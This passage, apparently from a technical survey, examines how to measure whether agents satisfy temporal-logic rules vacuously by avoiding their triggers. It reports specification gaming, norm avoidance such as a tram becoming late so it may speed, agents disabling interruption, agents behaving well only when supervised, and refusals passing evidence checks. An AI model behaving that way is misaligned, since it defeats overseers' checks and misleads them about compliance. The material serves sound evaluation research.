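At each event, the program checks for a response before it adds a new trigger. The order does not matter when each event records a single task, but one step of an agent's trace can be labeled with both A and B. F B is true if B holds at the same step as A, so when the required response is F B, the program should add the trigger first. For the rule "B at the next step", the original order is correct.

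### Obligations still open when the recording stops

A recording may stop after a trigger but before its response. *On the relevance of a business constraint to an event log* (Di Ciccio, Maggi and colleagues, 2018) handles such cases with four verdicts from research on monitoring running systems. A rule is permanently satisfied or permanently violated if no later event can change the verdict, and temporarily satisfied or temporarily violated if one can.

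The rule "whenever A, eventually B" can receive only the two temporary verdicts. It is temporarily violated after an A with no B yet, because B may still occur, and temporarily satisfied after B, because another A may follow. If the agent continues after the recording stops, a finite recording therefore cannot establish or refute the rule, no matter how much time has passed since A without B.

If the episode itself has ended, however, B can no longer occur, which is why Burattin and colleagues count pending triggers as violations. Bacchiani's episodes have a fixed length that is part of the task, so the last step acts as a deadline. But if the recording stopped because a simulator crashed or a tester ran out of time, the obligation is still open. The log should therefore include the reason each recording stopped.

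Suppose the trigger occurs in 100 recorded episodes. The agent responds to every trigger in 90 of them, 4 end normally with a trigger unanswered, and 6 recordings stop early with an obligation open. Compliance is then between 90% and 96%, depending on what would have happened in those 6. Excluding them gives 90/94, or about 96%, which is probably too high because an obligation is more likely to be open when the recording stops if the agent responds slowly or not at all.

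Adding a deadline to the rule removes most of this uncertainty. If B must follow within 20 steps of A, the rule is permanently violated once those steps pass without B, and any recording that covers them can show the violation.

### Counting episodes or counting triggers

The same log can give different compliance figures depending on whether one counts traces or triggers. Cecconi, De Giacomo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Interestingness of Temporal Logic Behavioral Specifications in Process Mining*, compare two published definitions of a measure called *support* on a log of three traces (a, b, c, d; a, b, c, a; and a, c). For the rule "whenever a occurs, b must follow later", one definition gives the fraction of traces that fully comply, 1/3 or 0.33, and the other gives the fraction of triggers (occurrences of a) that are later followed by b, 2/4 or 0.5.

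A slightly larger log shows how far apart the figures can be:

| Episode | Triggers and responses | Triggers | Answered | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B | 1 | 1 | satisfied |
| 2 | A B | 1 | 1 | satisfied |
| 3 | A B A B A B A | 4 | 3 | violated |
| 4 | none | 0 | 0 | satisfied |
| 5 | none | 0 | 0 | satisfied |

The agent satisfies the rule in four of the five episodes (80%), and the trigger rate is 60%. Compliance when triggered is two out of three (67%) counted by episode and five out of six (83%) counted by trigger. Cecconi and colleagues' own measure for a whole log averages each triggered episode's share of answered triggers, which gives 92%.

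Counting compliance by episode suits estimates of the satisfaction probability, since one unanswered trigger fails the episode. Counting by trigger is more useful for estimating how many failures to expect from an agent that meets the trigger many times a day. Engineers should say which count they used for each figure.

A single compliance figure for several obligations can also mislead. Cecconi, Barbaro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications*, describe a log in which one rule applies 100 times and always holds, while another applies twice and fails once. Averaging the two compliance rates gives 75%, which they consider misleading because only one of 102 triggers went unanswered. Pooling the triggers gives 99%, but for an engineer worried about rare triggers this is just as misleading, because it hides a rule that failed half the time. Reporting compliance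 separately for each obligation avoids both problems.

Conventions also differ for logs that contain no triggers. Burattin and colleagues describe an earlier pair of measures, the fulfilment ratio and the violation ratio, which are both 0 for such logs. A policy that avoids triggers therefore gets the same fulfilment ratio as one that never responds to them, and the same violation ratio as one that always responds. Cecconi, Barbaro and colleagues instead treat compliance as undefined for a trace without triggers and leave that trace out of the calculation for the log.

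### Rules that a log satisfies without activating them

Process miners often discover rules with software that fills templates such as "whenever _, eventually _" with every combination of tasks and keeps the rules that the log satisfies. Many of these rules are vacuous. Di Ciccio and colleagues imagine a log with 1,000 traces of "eat food, measure glucose" and one of "drink water, measure glucose". The rules "measure glucose after eating" and "measure glucose after drinking" both hold in every trace, but the second is triggered in only one.

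Vacuity checks that replace parts of a formula, as in hardware verification, can give different results for equivalent formulas. Di Ciccio and colleagues show this with two ways of writing "after each A, a B must come before the next A". If a test requires every part of the formula to matter, no trace can pass it for the version with a redundant part, but ordinary traces can pass it for the version without one.

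Their alternative depends only on the rule's meaning. At every step, a program tracks the current verdict (one of the four above) and the set of permitted tasks, which are those that could come next without permanently violating the rule. A step is *relevant* if it changes either the verdict or this set. A trace *activates* the rule if it contains at least one relevant step. A trace that satisfies the rule without activating it satisfies it vacuously.

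For the glucose rule, eating changes the verdict from temporarily satisfied to temporarily violated, and the next measurement changes it back. Under the rule "never both eat and measure", a measurement leaves the verdict unchanged but forbids eating from then on, so it is also relevant. The program marks the relevant transitions on the rule's automaton once and then replays each trace. This works for any finite-trace formula.

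Under Di Ciccio and colleagues' definition, every successful path in FrozenLake activates the whole formula, including the path around act, because reaching the goal changes the formula's verdict. The engineer therefore has to check G (act → F reset) on its own. The path around act then contains no relevant step, which agrees with the test that replaces reset with false. The two methods disagree on G ¬hole. No step on a safe path changes the verdict or the permitted set, so every safe path satisfies this rule vacuously under the definition. In the replacement test, hole mattered on every successful path.

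Counting activations is harder than detecting them. In the trace *drink, measure, eat, measure, measure, eat, eat, measure*, the person eats three times, but only two meals and two measurements are relevant. The third meal isn't relevant because a measurement is already due. Di Ciccio and colleagues conclude that no count suits every rule unless the log contains more information. For example, the third meal should count if it belonged to a different patient.

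They tested the method on two real logs. In one from a process-mining competition, they looked for rules requiring a sequence of three tasks to lead to a sequence of two others. The software found 1,272 such rules that the entire log satisfied only vacuously. In a log of traffic fines, two other multi-step rules were never violated, but only about 53% of the traces activated them. A summary that reported full compliance would have hidden that the rules didn't apply to almost half of the cases.

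### Measures for if-then rules

Cecconi, De Giacomo and colleagues go beyond a yes-or-no verdict. They borrow measures from *association rule mining*, which looks for patterns such as "customers who buy bread also buy butter". Their program checks at every step whether the trigger A holds and whether the target B holds. For an "eventually" rule, the target is the statement that the response occurs now or later. Treating the resulting frequencies as probabilities gives measures such as these:

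| Measure | Definition | Meaning for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | P(A) | How often the trigger occurs |
| Confidence | P(B given A) | Compliance when triggered |
| Support | P(A and B) | How often the trigger occurs and gets its response |
| Specificity | P(not B given not A) | How often the target is false without the trigger |
| Lift | P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) | How much likelier the target is with the trigger than overall |

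Lift and specificity can detect a response that occurs whether or not the trigger does. For the cleaning robot that always ends on its charger, "the robot reaches the charger now or later" is true at every step, so lift is 1 and specificity is 0. If the trigger never occurs under a policy, coverage and support are 0, and confidence and lift are undefined.

These results depend on what the engineer chooses as the trigger. The engineer can also write the same rule as "at every step, either A is false or B follows". If "every step" is the trigger, an agent that avoids A gets a confidence of 1, and the measure no longer shows that the agent avoids A.

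To compare the measures, Cecconi, De Giacomo and colleagues generated logs from known rules, used software to propose additional rules that the logs satisfied at least loosely, and checked which measures ranked the known rules highest. Confidence tied for first place, and did so again after they randomly deleted or duplicated 5% of the events. They also tested the measures on records of 1,050 sepsis cases at a hospital, using 100 rules from a model that medical experts had helped to build, and confidence tied for second place. Recall, the probability of A given B, came first but accepted far more incorrect rules. Support came 31st of 36 measures and coverage 32nd. Coverage's low rank is unsurprising, because it measures how often a rule applies and the test was about which rules are genuine.

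Another of their experiments is more relevant to trigger avoidance. They started with a log that always obeyed the rule "whenever e, eventually f" and deleted a growing share of either the triggers (e) or the responses (f). Deleting responses lowered all the measures they plotted, but deleting triggers left most of them nearly unchanged until almost no triggers remained. Some measures stayed constant until every trigger was gone, then became undefined.

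A policy that gradually learned to avoid its trigger would change a log in much the same way. An engineer who tracked only compliance might not notice until the trigger stopped occurring and compliance could no longer be measured, so monitoring should track the trigger rate separately. This is an inference from business logs, since none of these process-mining studies examined a trained agent. The rankings may not carry over, because training selects behaviour that satisfies the rule, whereas these measures were designed to find rules in existing behaviour.

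### What a small number of triggers can show

If the trigger rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no trigger in 300 independent episodes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An engineer who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For larger samples, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes, so it takes about 3,000 episodes without a trigger to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. These episodes provide no evidence about compliance, because the agent never faced the trigger in them.

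Suppose an engineer records 1,000 successful episodes, and the trigger occurs in 10 of them. From the 1,000 successes, the engineer can conclude that the satisfaction probability is above 99.7%. But only 10 episodes tested the response. An agent with 74% compliance would pass all 10 about 5% of the time, so the engineer can only conclude that compliance is above about 74%. If one of the 10 had failed, the bound would drop to about 61%.

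The number of episodes needed for a useful bound grows quickly when the trigger is rare:

| Triggered episodes, all compliant | Compliance shown to exceed (95% confidence) | Episodes needed on average at a 1% trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 29 | 90% | 2,900 |
| 59 | 95% | 5,900 |
| 299 | 99% | 29,900 |

These bounds hold only if the log also contains the failures. If the log keeps only successful episodes, every triggered episode in it is compliant by definition, so even 299 of them would be no evidence of the agent's actual compliance rate.

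The bounds also assume that the episodes are independent. Ten triggers in one episode may all depend on the same early decision, so they can't be counted as ten triggered episodes. A single compliant episode shows only that the per-episode compliance rate is above 5%. In deterministic FrozenLake, where a fixed policy produces the same episode every time, these bounds don't apply and one recorded episode is enough.

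Cecconi, Barbaro and colleagues propose estimates that rely on a stronger assumption, that the log contains every trace the process can produce. They plan to remove this assumption in later work. It does not hold when triggers are rare. An agent with a trigger rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of producing no trigger in 1,000 episodes.

### When test conditions differ from deployment

Episodes from training usually include exploration, which changes both the trigger rate and compliance. Suppose a FrozenLake player follows the path around act and passes one square from which a wrong move leads onto act. With exploration off, the player never makes that move. It makes the move on 0.5% of visits to the square when 2% of moves are random, and on 7.5% of visits when 30% are random.

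Exploration can also make the response fail. Suppose the player knows the three moves from act to reset perfectly, and any wrong move makes the response fail. With 2% random moves, each move is correct with probability 0.985, since a random move is still correct a quarter of the time, and measured compliance is 0.985³, or 96%. With 30% random moves, it is only 47%. Both figures describe the player with exploration switched on. The episodes should be recorded with exploration off unless the deployed policy will itself choose some moves at random, in which case the test has to keep that randomness.

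Both estimates also depend on the starting states. Suppose a tester always starts a delivery cart at the depot, where it meets the trigger in 1% of episodes and always responds. In deployment, a fifth of its trips will start in a busy aisle, where it meets the trigger in 30% of episodes and responds in 80% of those. The test gives a trigger rate of 1% and compliance of 100%. In deployment, the trigger rate will be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%, and compliance will be about 82%, because most of the triggers will come from the aisle. If the tester had recorded episodes from both places, in any proportion, they could have reweighted the results to match deployment, but they can't correct for a starting place the test left out.

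Recordings of an earlier policy can also mislead. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy shapes the distribution of states it encounters. Retraining can therefore change the trigger rate even if the environment and starting states stay the same, so each new version of the policy needs new recordings.

### Making the trigger more common

If every episode starts just after the trigger, with the automaton set to "outstanding", an engineer needs only 299 compliant episodes to show that compliance from those starts is above 99%. With ordinary episodes and a trigger rate of 1%, the engineer would need an average of 29,900. But the result depends on which starting states the engineer chooses. Suppose an agent can meet the trigger at two places, and responds in every episode at one and in half at the other. Testing both equally gives compliance of 75%. If 90% of the agent's own triggers occur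 at the harder place, its compliance in deployment will be 55%. These tests also don't measure the trigger rate.

*Importance sampling* can estimate the original policy's trigger rate and compliance from episodes recorded under a modified policy that meets the trigger more often. To correct for the change in policy, the engineer weights each episode by the probability of the agent's actions under the original policy divided by their probability under the modified one. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the engineer doesn't need to know them.

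Suppose the original policy steps onto the trigger at a fork with probability 0.01, and the modified policy does so with probability 0.5. Each triggered episode gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and every other episode gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 500 of 1,000 episodes contain the trigger and the agent responds in 450 of those, the estimated trigger rate is 500 × 0.02/1,000 = 1% and estimated compliance is 450/500 = 90%. Sampling 1,000 episodes from the original policy would produce about 10 triggers and one failure, too few to estimate compliance precisely.

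The method works best when the modified policy differs from the original at only a few decisions. An episode's weight is the product of its per-move weights, so if the original policy is 1.8 times as likely as the modified one to make each of 20 moves, the episode's weight is 1.8²⁰, or more than 100,000. A few such episodes can dominate the estimate.

Importance sampling also can't estimate compliance for a policy that never meets the trigger. Every triggered episode has a weight of 0, so the estimated trigger rate is correctly 0 and compliance is undefined. Starting the agent just after the trigger still shows how it would respond if something other than its own decisions caused the trigger, such as a person stepping in front of the cart.

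## Training experiments that compare avoiding and complying policies

In a small enough world, an engineer can calculate trigger rates and vacuity scores exactly, without sampling episodes. Bacchiani's experiments do this for agents trained under three different rewards. In one world, FrozenLake, the agents satisfied the formula equally well and earned equal native return, but the choice of reward changed how often they avoided the trigger. The other worlds show several ways such a comparison can be uninformative or end up measuring something else.

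### Training and labelling

Each agent learned from the native reward, the acceptance reward, or the acceptance reward with shaping. All used Q-learning on the same paired states, so even an agent trained on the native reward could tell whether a reset was outstanding, although its reward never depended on this. In most worlds Bacchiani trained 50 agents per reward, each with its own random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices).

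Training used increasingly large episode budgets and stopped at the first one that brought the agent within a millionth of the exact optimum. Because the worlds are small and their probabilities are known, a program can compute this optimum by working backwards from the last step. The standard budgets ran from 1,000 to 10,000 episodes for native reward, from 3,000 to 50,000 for acceptance reward, and from 500 to 3,000 for shaping.

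Bacchiani sorts the results into "regimes". Five of them describe trained agents, and the sixth concerns experiments that weaken a clause and retrain.

| Regime | When it applies | Worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Policies match in satisfaction and native return, but some reward gives more vacuous policies than the others | FrozenLake |
| Invariance | The floor shows that the environment fixes the clause's role, or all learned policies agree | Taxi, OfficeWorld (hazard), Water Tank |
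| Attenuation | Scores vary between policies, but no reward clearly raises or lowers them | OfficeWorld (two orders) |
| Reward/satisfaction trade-off | The policy with the best native return is not the one that best satisfies the formula | Safe Interruptibility, Water Tank under native reward |
| Learnability or stability split | A satisfying policy exists, but some rewards fail to find it or need far more training | Two shield grids, Absent Supervisor, Whisky and Gold |

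### FrozenLake

On Bacchiani's map, the floor for `reset` is 0 and both routes give the same native return, so a policy does not have to avoid `act`.

Acceptance reward nevertheless produced more vacuous policies than the other two rewards. Its mean matched-reference excess was +0.237, with a 95% interval from 0.145 to 0.325, and 44 of its 50 policies had a positive excess. The mean was −0.165 (−0.270 to −0.060) with shaping. It was −0.073 (−0.190 to 0.033) with native reward, which is compatible with no effect. One of the native-reward policies did not satisfy the formula, so it has no score. Bacchiani obtained the intervals by resampling the trained policies and rebuilding the matched sets each time.

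An excess of 0.237 is hard to picture, but the counts behind it can be worked out. Each of these policies always produces the same episode, so its vacuity score is either 0 or 1. Suppose that all 149 satisfying policies match one another. Every policy that avoids act then has a positive excess and every policy that crosses it has a negative one, so 44 of the 50 acceptance-reward policies must avoid act. Only one pair of counts for the other two rewards then fits the published averages:

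| Reward | Policies that avoid act | Share | Mean excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 44 of 50 | 88% | +0.237 |
| Native | 28 of 49 | 57% | −0.073 |
| Shaping | 24 of 50 | 48% | −0.165 |

These counts are reconstructed, but they reproduce all three averages to three decimal places. Based on them, acceptance reward and shaping differ by 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 23 to 57. The 9-point difference between native reward and shaping could easily be due to chance.

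The counts also help explain the negative excess for shaping. Excesses within a matched set always add up to zero, because each policy is compared with the rest. If acceptance reward scores well above zero, the other rewards must on average score below zero. Without the acceptance-reward policies, the mean excess would be only about −0.05 for shaping and about +0.05 for native reward. Nearly half of the agents trained with shaping still went around act, so shaping did not draw agents towards it.

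The native-reward agents show that a policy can get the best vacuity score without having had any reason to learn the rule. Bacchiani reports the same native return for all three rewards, so the one policy that failed the formula presumably reached the goal after crossing act without a reset. On the reconstructed counts, 22 native-reward policies crossed act and 21 of them went on to reset, although no reward ever depended on it. The most likely explanation is that reset lies on most of the short routes from act to the goal. These 21 policies have a vacuity score of 0, which shows that the response occurred when the formula required it, but not that the agent would take a longer route to respond.

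It is still unclear why acceptance reward leads to more avoidance. The result fits the hypothesis that agents repeat their first success. Under acceptance reward, an early episode that crosses act and misses reset earns nothing, whereas under native reward it earns as much as any other arrival at the goal. Early rewards therefore favour avoiding routes only under acceptance reward. But Bacchiani did not record first successes, and training budgets also differed between rewards. Acceptance-reward agents trained for at least 3,000 episodes and shaped agents for at most 3,000. Since exploration declines during training, the two groups also explored for different lengths of time. Training every group for the same number of episodes would separate the effect of the reward from that of the schedule.

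### Robustness checks

Because the finding rests on one map, Bacchiani repeated the experiment with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller, with SARSA instead of Q-learning, and with other learning rates and exploration schedules. Bacchiani concludes that the result is hard to dismiss as an accident of one seed or the reward's scale.

Rescaling the rewards is the weakest of these checks. If a Q-learning table starts at zero, multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every entry by ten, and the agent makes the same choices. This check can reveal a software bug or an effect of the stopping rule, but it was very unlikely to change the avoidance rate. SARSA and the altered schedules are more informative because they change what the agent learns from each episode. All of the checks use a table of values on the same small grid, so they do not show whether another map or a neural network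 would give the same ranking.

### Taxi and the meaning of "invariance"

In Taxi, the cab had 22 steps to deliver its passenger, and Bacchiani's maintenance rule required it to visit a location called R after entering the maintenance area. Every trained policy delivered the passenger but stayed out of that area, so each satisfied the rule vacuously. Bacchiani calls this invariance and describes it as a case where the environment has already fixed the rule's role.

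Bacchiani reports no floor for Taxi, so the evidence given for this is the agreement among the learners. A floor would show whether a cab can enter the maintenance area, visit R and still deliver the passenger in time. If it can, the agents could have triggered the rule but all avoided doing so. Native reward would have favored avoiding it, because the standard game deducts a point for each step and a detour takes steps.

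The Taxi experiment is also much smaller than the FrozenLake one, with five seeds per reward. If acceptance reward led to avoidance in 88% of runs, as it apparently did on FrozenLake, all five runs would avoid the trigger 53% of the time, so five agreeing runs are weak evidence about any one reward. Pooling the rewards helps, since fifteen avoiding runs out of fifteen would be very unlikely with the mixture seen on FrozenLake. But fifteen runs can only establish, at 95% confidence, that at least 82% of such runs avoid the trigger, and they establish nothing about policies that none of the three rewards favours.

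The label matters because Bacchiani's advice depends on it. Bacchiani advises engineers to record an invariant clause as a property of the environment and give the learner no credit for it. For clauses with high vacuity, the advice is to write tests that force the trigger. The Taxi clause is both invariant and highly vacuous. An engineer who followed only the first recommendation would record the avoidance as a property of the map and might never find out what the cab does after entering the maintenance area.

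A stricter rule would call a clause invariant only after a calculation has shown that it is, and would describe cases like Taxi as "uniform avoidance, cause unknown". This would take little extra work here, because Bacchiani already has an exact model of the world.

### Worlds where the clause always or never mattered

OfficeWorld is a grid in which an agent fetches coffee and mail and takes them to an office. In the hazard variant, the agent must also never step on a decoration. A free route around the decorations exists, and agents took it under all three rewards, including the native reward. Bacchiani again assigns invariance. The case has little to do with trigger avoidance, because the formula forbids stepping on decorations outright. The prohibition had no visible effect on training, since agents trained without it behaved the same way.

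FrozenLake also has a free route around act. It avoids the invariance label only because some agents took the other route. Bacchiani's definition lists "zero-cost rerouting" with topology and physics as things that can fix a clause's role, but agents don't have to take a free alternative.

In Water Tank, physics does seem to prevent the agent from avoiding the task. A controller opens and closes a valve to keep the water level within bounds. Whenever it switches the valve, it must leave the valve in the new position for the next two steps. It could avoid this obligation only by never switching, but the tank would then eventually overflow or run dry. Bacchiani trained 50 agents on each of the two switching rules under acceptance reward and under shaping. They satisfied the formula with probability close to 1, and the vacuity score for both rules was 0.

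An engineer cannot prove this kind of invariance from the floor, because the floor is also 0 in FrozenLake, where most acceptance-reward agents avoided the trigger. Showing that every successful policy must exercise a clause requires the highest possible score, which the same linear programme can find if the condition S ≤ v·P is changed to S ≥ v·P. If the highest score is also 0, no policy that succeeds often enough can avoid the trigger at all.

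For native reward, Bacchiani calculated the best Water Tank policy exactly instead of training one. This policy gets more reward than the other agents but satisfies the formula less often, so comparing its vacuity with theirs would be unfair.

### Two equally easy ways to succeed

OfficeWorld's other variant allows coffee and mail in either order. Bacchiani counts 300 policies for this variant, from three rewards, 50 seeds and two audited orders. All of them satisfied the formula with certainty and earned the same return, and each order was vacuous in about half of the runs. The intervals for the mean excess included zero under every reward.

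When both orders are counted together, a share of one half follows from the set-up, since each policy normally uses one order and leaves the other unused. No reward pushed agents towards a particular order. The two orders require the same number of errands, so neither is harder to discover, whereas on FrozenLake an agent that crosses act has to meet one more condition than an agent that goes around it. A reward-dependent preference appeared only in FrozenLake, where one kind of success was harder to find. Two worlds can't establish the pattern, but one could test it by moving reset gradually further from the route between act and the goal.

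### Worlds where some rewards failed

Bacchiani also ported two grids from published work on shields. In the 9×9 grid, the agent must visit coloured squares in order without hitting a wall, and after touching a bomb three times in a row, it must avoid the bomb at the next step. In the 15×9 grid, a moving enemy replaces the bombs, and whenever the agent comes near the enemy, it must later get away.

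| Grid | Native reward | Acceptance reward | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9, bombs | 0 of 28 agents satisfied the formula | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| 15×9, moving enemy | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Training still failed when Bacchiani extended it to one million episodes with native reward and two million with acceptance reward. With reward shaping, it needed at most 3,000 episodes. An agent acting at random almost never visits every colour in order without a mistake, which it must do to earn the acceptance reward.

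Both grids contain a trigger and a response, and together they produced 39 successful agents, so they would have been a good place to look for avoidance. Bacchiani reports only how often the agents satisfied the formula. Without vacuity scores, we can't tell whether the shaped agents learned to move away from the enemy or learned never to go near it. A matched comparison between rewards was impossible because two of them produced no successful policies, but Bacchiani could still have reported a vacuity score for each shaped agent and a floor for each grid.

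The last three worlds come from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games that DeepMind researchers designed to expose unsafe behaviour. In Safe Interruptibility, 47 of 50 native-reward agents pressed the button that disables interruption, so they never satisfied the formula. All 100 agents trained on acceptance reward or shaping did not press it and reached the maximum satisfaction probability of 0.5. In Whisky and Gold, drinking whisky makes all later moves unreliable. Staying sober earns more native reward, but after the standard amount of training only 27 of the 50 native-reward agents satisfied the formula with certainty, compared with all 50 under each of the other rewards, a gap that closed with more training.

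Absent Supervisor is the most relevant of the three to vacuity. The agent must reach the goal and avoid the punishable square whenever the supervisor is absent. All 50 shaped agents satisfied these requirements with probability 1, and all the others did so with probability 0.5. A probability of 0.5 would be expected from an agent that behaves well only under supervision, if the supervisor is absent in half of the episodes.

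On that reading, both groups have a trigger rate of 0.5, but compliance is 0 for the unshaped agents and 1 for the shaped agents. The unshaped agents' vacuity score is 1, the same as a perfect avoider's, even though they cannot avoid the trigger because they have no influence over the supervisor. The shaped agents would score 0.5, the lowest possible score for an agent that always satisfies the formula.

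The label "split" also covers two different failures here. With acceptance reward, 0.5 means that the agents missed a better policy. With native reward, 0.5 may be the result of maximizing the reward, since the original game penalizes the shortcut only when the supervisor is watching. The result would then reflect a trade-off, and more training would not help.

### How well the study tests detection

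A check for trigger avoidance must distinguish policies that avoid the trigger from policies that comply with the obligation, so it can only be tested where both exist. Among the obligations in these experiments, both are known to exist only on FrozenLake. The score separated them perfectly there, but this was almost guaranteed, because the score is 1 exactly when the label `act` never appears in a policy's single episode. Searching each trace for `act` would have sorted the satisfying policies the same way.

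The experiment does show that the problem occurs. Training on a standard reward produced dozens of policies that had never encountered a situation where the rule applied, alongside others that had, and neither satisfaction probability nor native return distinguished the two groups. Before this experiment, the argument that acceptance reward leaves a policy free to either avoid or comply was theoretical, and it gave no reason to expect avoidance to be more common.

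The experiment's design limits how far the finding extends. Standard FrozenLake has no act or reset square, so Bacchiani wrote the reset rule for the audit and placed the squares so that both routes would be equally good. Natural tasks might rarely contain such an exact tie. If complying takes even one extra step, an agent with a native reward for speed has a reason to avoid the trigger, and there may be no complying policies for the matched comparison. Bacchiani acknowledges that the matched-excess claim rests on this one world, and that small environments limit what can be concluded about deep reinforcement learning or continuous control.

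Bacchiani does not report forcing the trigger on the policies with high vacuity, though this test would have taken little effort. Placing each of the 44 avoiding agents on act, with a reset still due, would have shown how many could respond. If reset does lie on most routes from act to the goal, many of them might have passed without learning anything about the rule. A harder version would therefore start them where the shortest route to the goal does not pass through reset.

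The study has a single author, who has published the code and data. No independent replication appears to exist yet.

### Related measurements on other agents

No study of deep reinforcement learning appears to have compared rewards by trigger rate or vacuity score. *DeepLTL* (2024), which trains neural networks to follow many different temporal-logic formulas, follows the usual practice of evaluating agents by satisfaction probability and efficiency. Part of one formula requires an agent that visits any of four letters on a grid to then visit three others in order. An agent that avoids all four letters would look successful on satisfaction probability, and probably on efficiency too, since it has fewer places to visit.

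The closest concept in reinforcement learning is "norm avoidance", in which an agent creates an exception that frees it from a rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) defines norm avoidance and tests it in six small deterministic worlds. In one world, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is behind schedule. The policy with the highest reward waits at the stop to collect more passengers, becomes late, and then speeds legally. The reward-maximising policy behaved as intended in only one of the six worlds, where a car had to drive on the pavement because the road was blocked and there was no way round. Three methods that put norms ahead of reward behaved as intended in four, five and six of the worlds.

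Alcaraz does not calculate vacuity scores, but the tram example shows that they can miss avoidance. The speed rule has the form "whenever the tram is on time, it must not speed", so the agent can switch off the trigger by becoming late. The strengthened formula is "the tram is never on time". The tram was on time when it arrived at the stop, so the episode violates this formula and counts as a witness. The vacuity score is 0, and the trigger rate per episode is 1. Neither measure detects the avoidance, because the trigger held at the start and the agent ended it later. To detect it, an engineer would have to measure the share of steps on which the rule applied and compare it with the share for a tram that leaves on time.

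For language-model agents, *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) comes closest to such a comparison. It uses temporal logic to express rules about the order and content of an agent's tool calls (its requests to outside programs). Half of the training reward is the weighted share of rules satisfied, and the other half depends on the correctness of the answer and on similarity to a reference sequence of calls. Training a small model with this reward raised its average compliance on twelve procedures from 0.56 to 0.78 and its share of correct answers from 13% to 57%.

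On one simplified procedure, a pair of nested loops, correct answers instead fell after training from six of seven test tasks to one, and compliance fell from 0.96 to 0.56. Elkoussy and Perez call the result before training "a near-vacuous pass" because the untrained model made very few calls, which satisfied the outer rule without running the inner loop. After training, the model attempted the inner loop and broke the rules that apply inside it. Seven tasks are too few for firm conclusions, but the example shows that compliance can fall because an agent has begun to attempt the steps the rules govern.

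Elkoussy and Perez also warn that a model rewarded only for compliance could learn to make few or no tool calls. Under their definitions, doing so would break many of their benchmark's rules, which require particular tools to run a particular number of times. The danger is greater for conditional rules such as "every search must lead to a citation", which an agent can satisfy by never searching.

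In a separate experiment by Elkoussy and Perez, agents passed a check vacuously because of their instructions, not their training. The check required every file or function named in an answer to have appeared in something the agent had read. When agents were told to refuse if they lacked evidence, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that passed rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but only 3.4% of its answers both passed and were correct. For the larger models, most of the gain came from refusals, which pass automatically because they name no files or functions. The agents were not at fault for refusing as instructed, but a reader who saw only the pass rate would think they had become better at finding evidence.

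None of this work measures trigger avoidance in language-model agents, and the tools for doing so are only starting to appear. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) writes each rule as two formulas, one for when it applies and one for what it then requires. This separation is needed to count triggers and responses. *Bounded Loops* (2026) examines the software that runs language-model agents and checks their work, often with test suites and handwritten commands. It reports that these checks have no equivalent of automatic vacuity detection, and proposes borrowing the idea from hardware verification but does not attempt it.

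## Published specifications and the test of weakening a clause and retraining

Four recent papers on training agents from temporal-logic formulas report how often, how quickly or how many times the agents succeeded, but none reports a trigger rate. Most of their tasks contain no trigger, so there was usually no such rate to measure. When a formula does have a clause with a trigger, an engineer may also want to know whether that clause influenced training. The obvious test is to weaken the clause, retrain and compare the agents, but the results are easy to misread.

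### What published evaluations report

*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2025) used one task in each of three simulated worlds. The agent had to visit coloured regions or press buttons repeatedly, and in two of the worlds it also had to avoid something. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi trained three simulated robots on five kinds of task, such as reaching two goals in order or reaching one goal without entering a forbidden region. They also trained a robot arm to reach three points in a cabinet without hitting the wall or the table. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) trained a four-legged robot on three formulas and a grid-world agent on a counting task. *DeepLTL*, the fourth paper, has the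 largest set of test formulas.

| Paper | Tasks | Tasks with a trigger | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepLTL* | 26 | 4 | Success rate, steps needed, visits to accepting states, steps spent in a target region |
| Shah and colleagues | 3 | 0 | Visits to accepting states, native reward |
| *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* | 6 | 0 | Success rate, reward |
| Brozovich and colleagues | 4 | 1 | Average reward, accuracy in recovering the automaton's state |

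(The count for *DeepLTL* leaves out randomly generated tasks and a few supplementary tests, three of which also contain triggers.)

A rule such as "never enter the blue region" has no trigger, so an agent that stays out is doing what the designer asked. Only five of the tasks have a trigger that an agent could avoid, and all five formulas allow the agent to succeed without meeting it.

One of them is the letter-grid task mentioned earlier, in which visiting any of four letters obliges the agent to visit three others in order. The task also requires two further letters, so an agent that avoids the trigger needs only two letters, while one that meets it needs six. *DeepLTL* compares its own method on this task with GCRL-LTL, an older method that plans a route through the automaton and pursues one letter at a time. Both succeeded in every episode, but they took very different numbers of steps:

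| Task | Letters needed | Steps, DeepLTL | Steps, GCRL-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit d, then b | 2 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| Visit twelve letters in order | 12 | 43.3 | 60.2 |
| The task with the trigger | 2 or 6 | 9.5 | 25.6 |

On the twelve-letter task, DeepLTL needed about 3.6 steps per letter and GCRL-LTL about 5. At those rates, six letters would take about 22 and 30 steps. The step counts therefore suggest that the DeepLTL agents usually avoided the trigger, while the GCRL-LTL agents usually met it and complied. However, the GCRL-LTL agents may instead have made long detours around the trigger letters. Counting the episodes that contained any of those letters would have shown which they did.

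The survey of formal methods in robot learning by Manganaris and colleagues does not discuss vacuity or trigger rates either, but it describes a related problem. Rules about returning somewhere repeatedly "can have trivial solutions" if the agent has no other objective. For example, a robot told to keep going back to its charging station can stay there. The survey recommends more research on combining such rules with an ordinary reward, such as one for collecting objects, so that the robot has a reason to leave.

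### Weakening a clause and retraining

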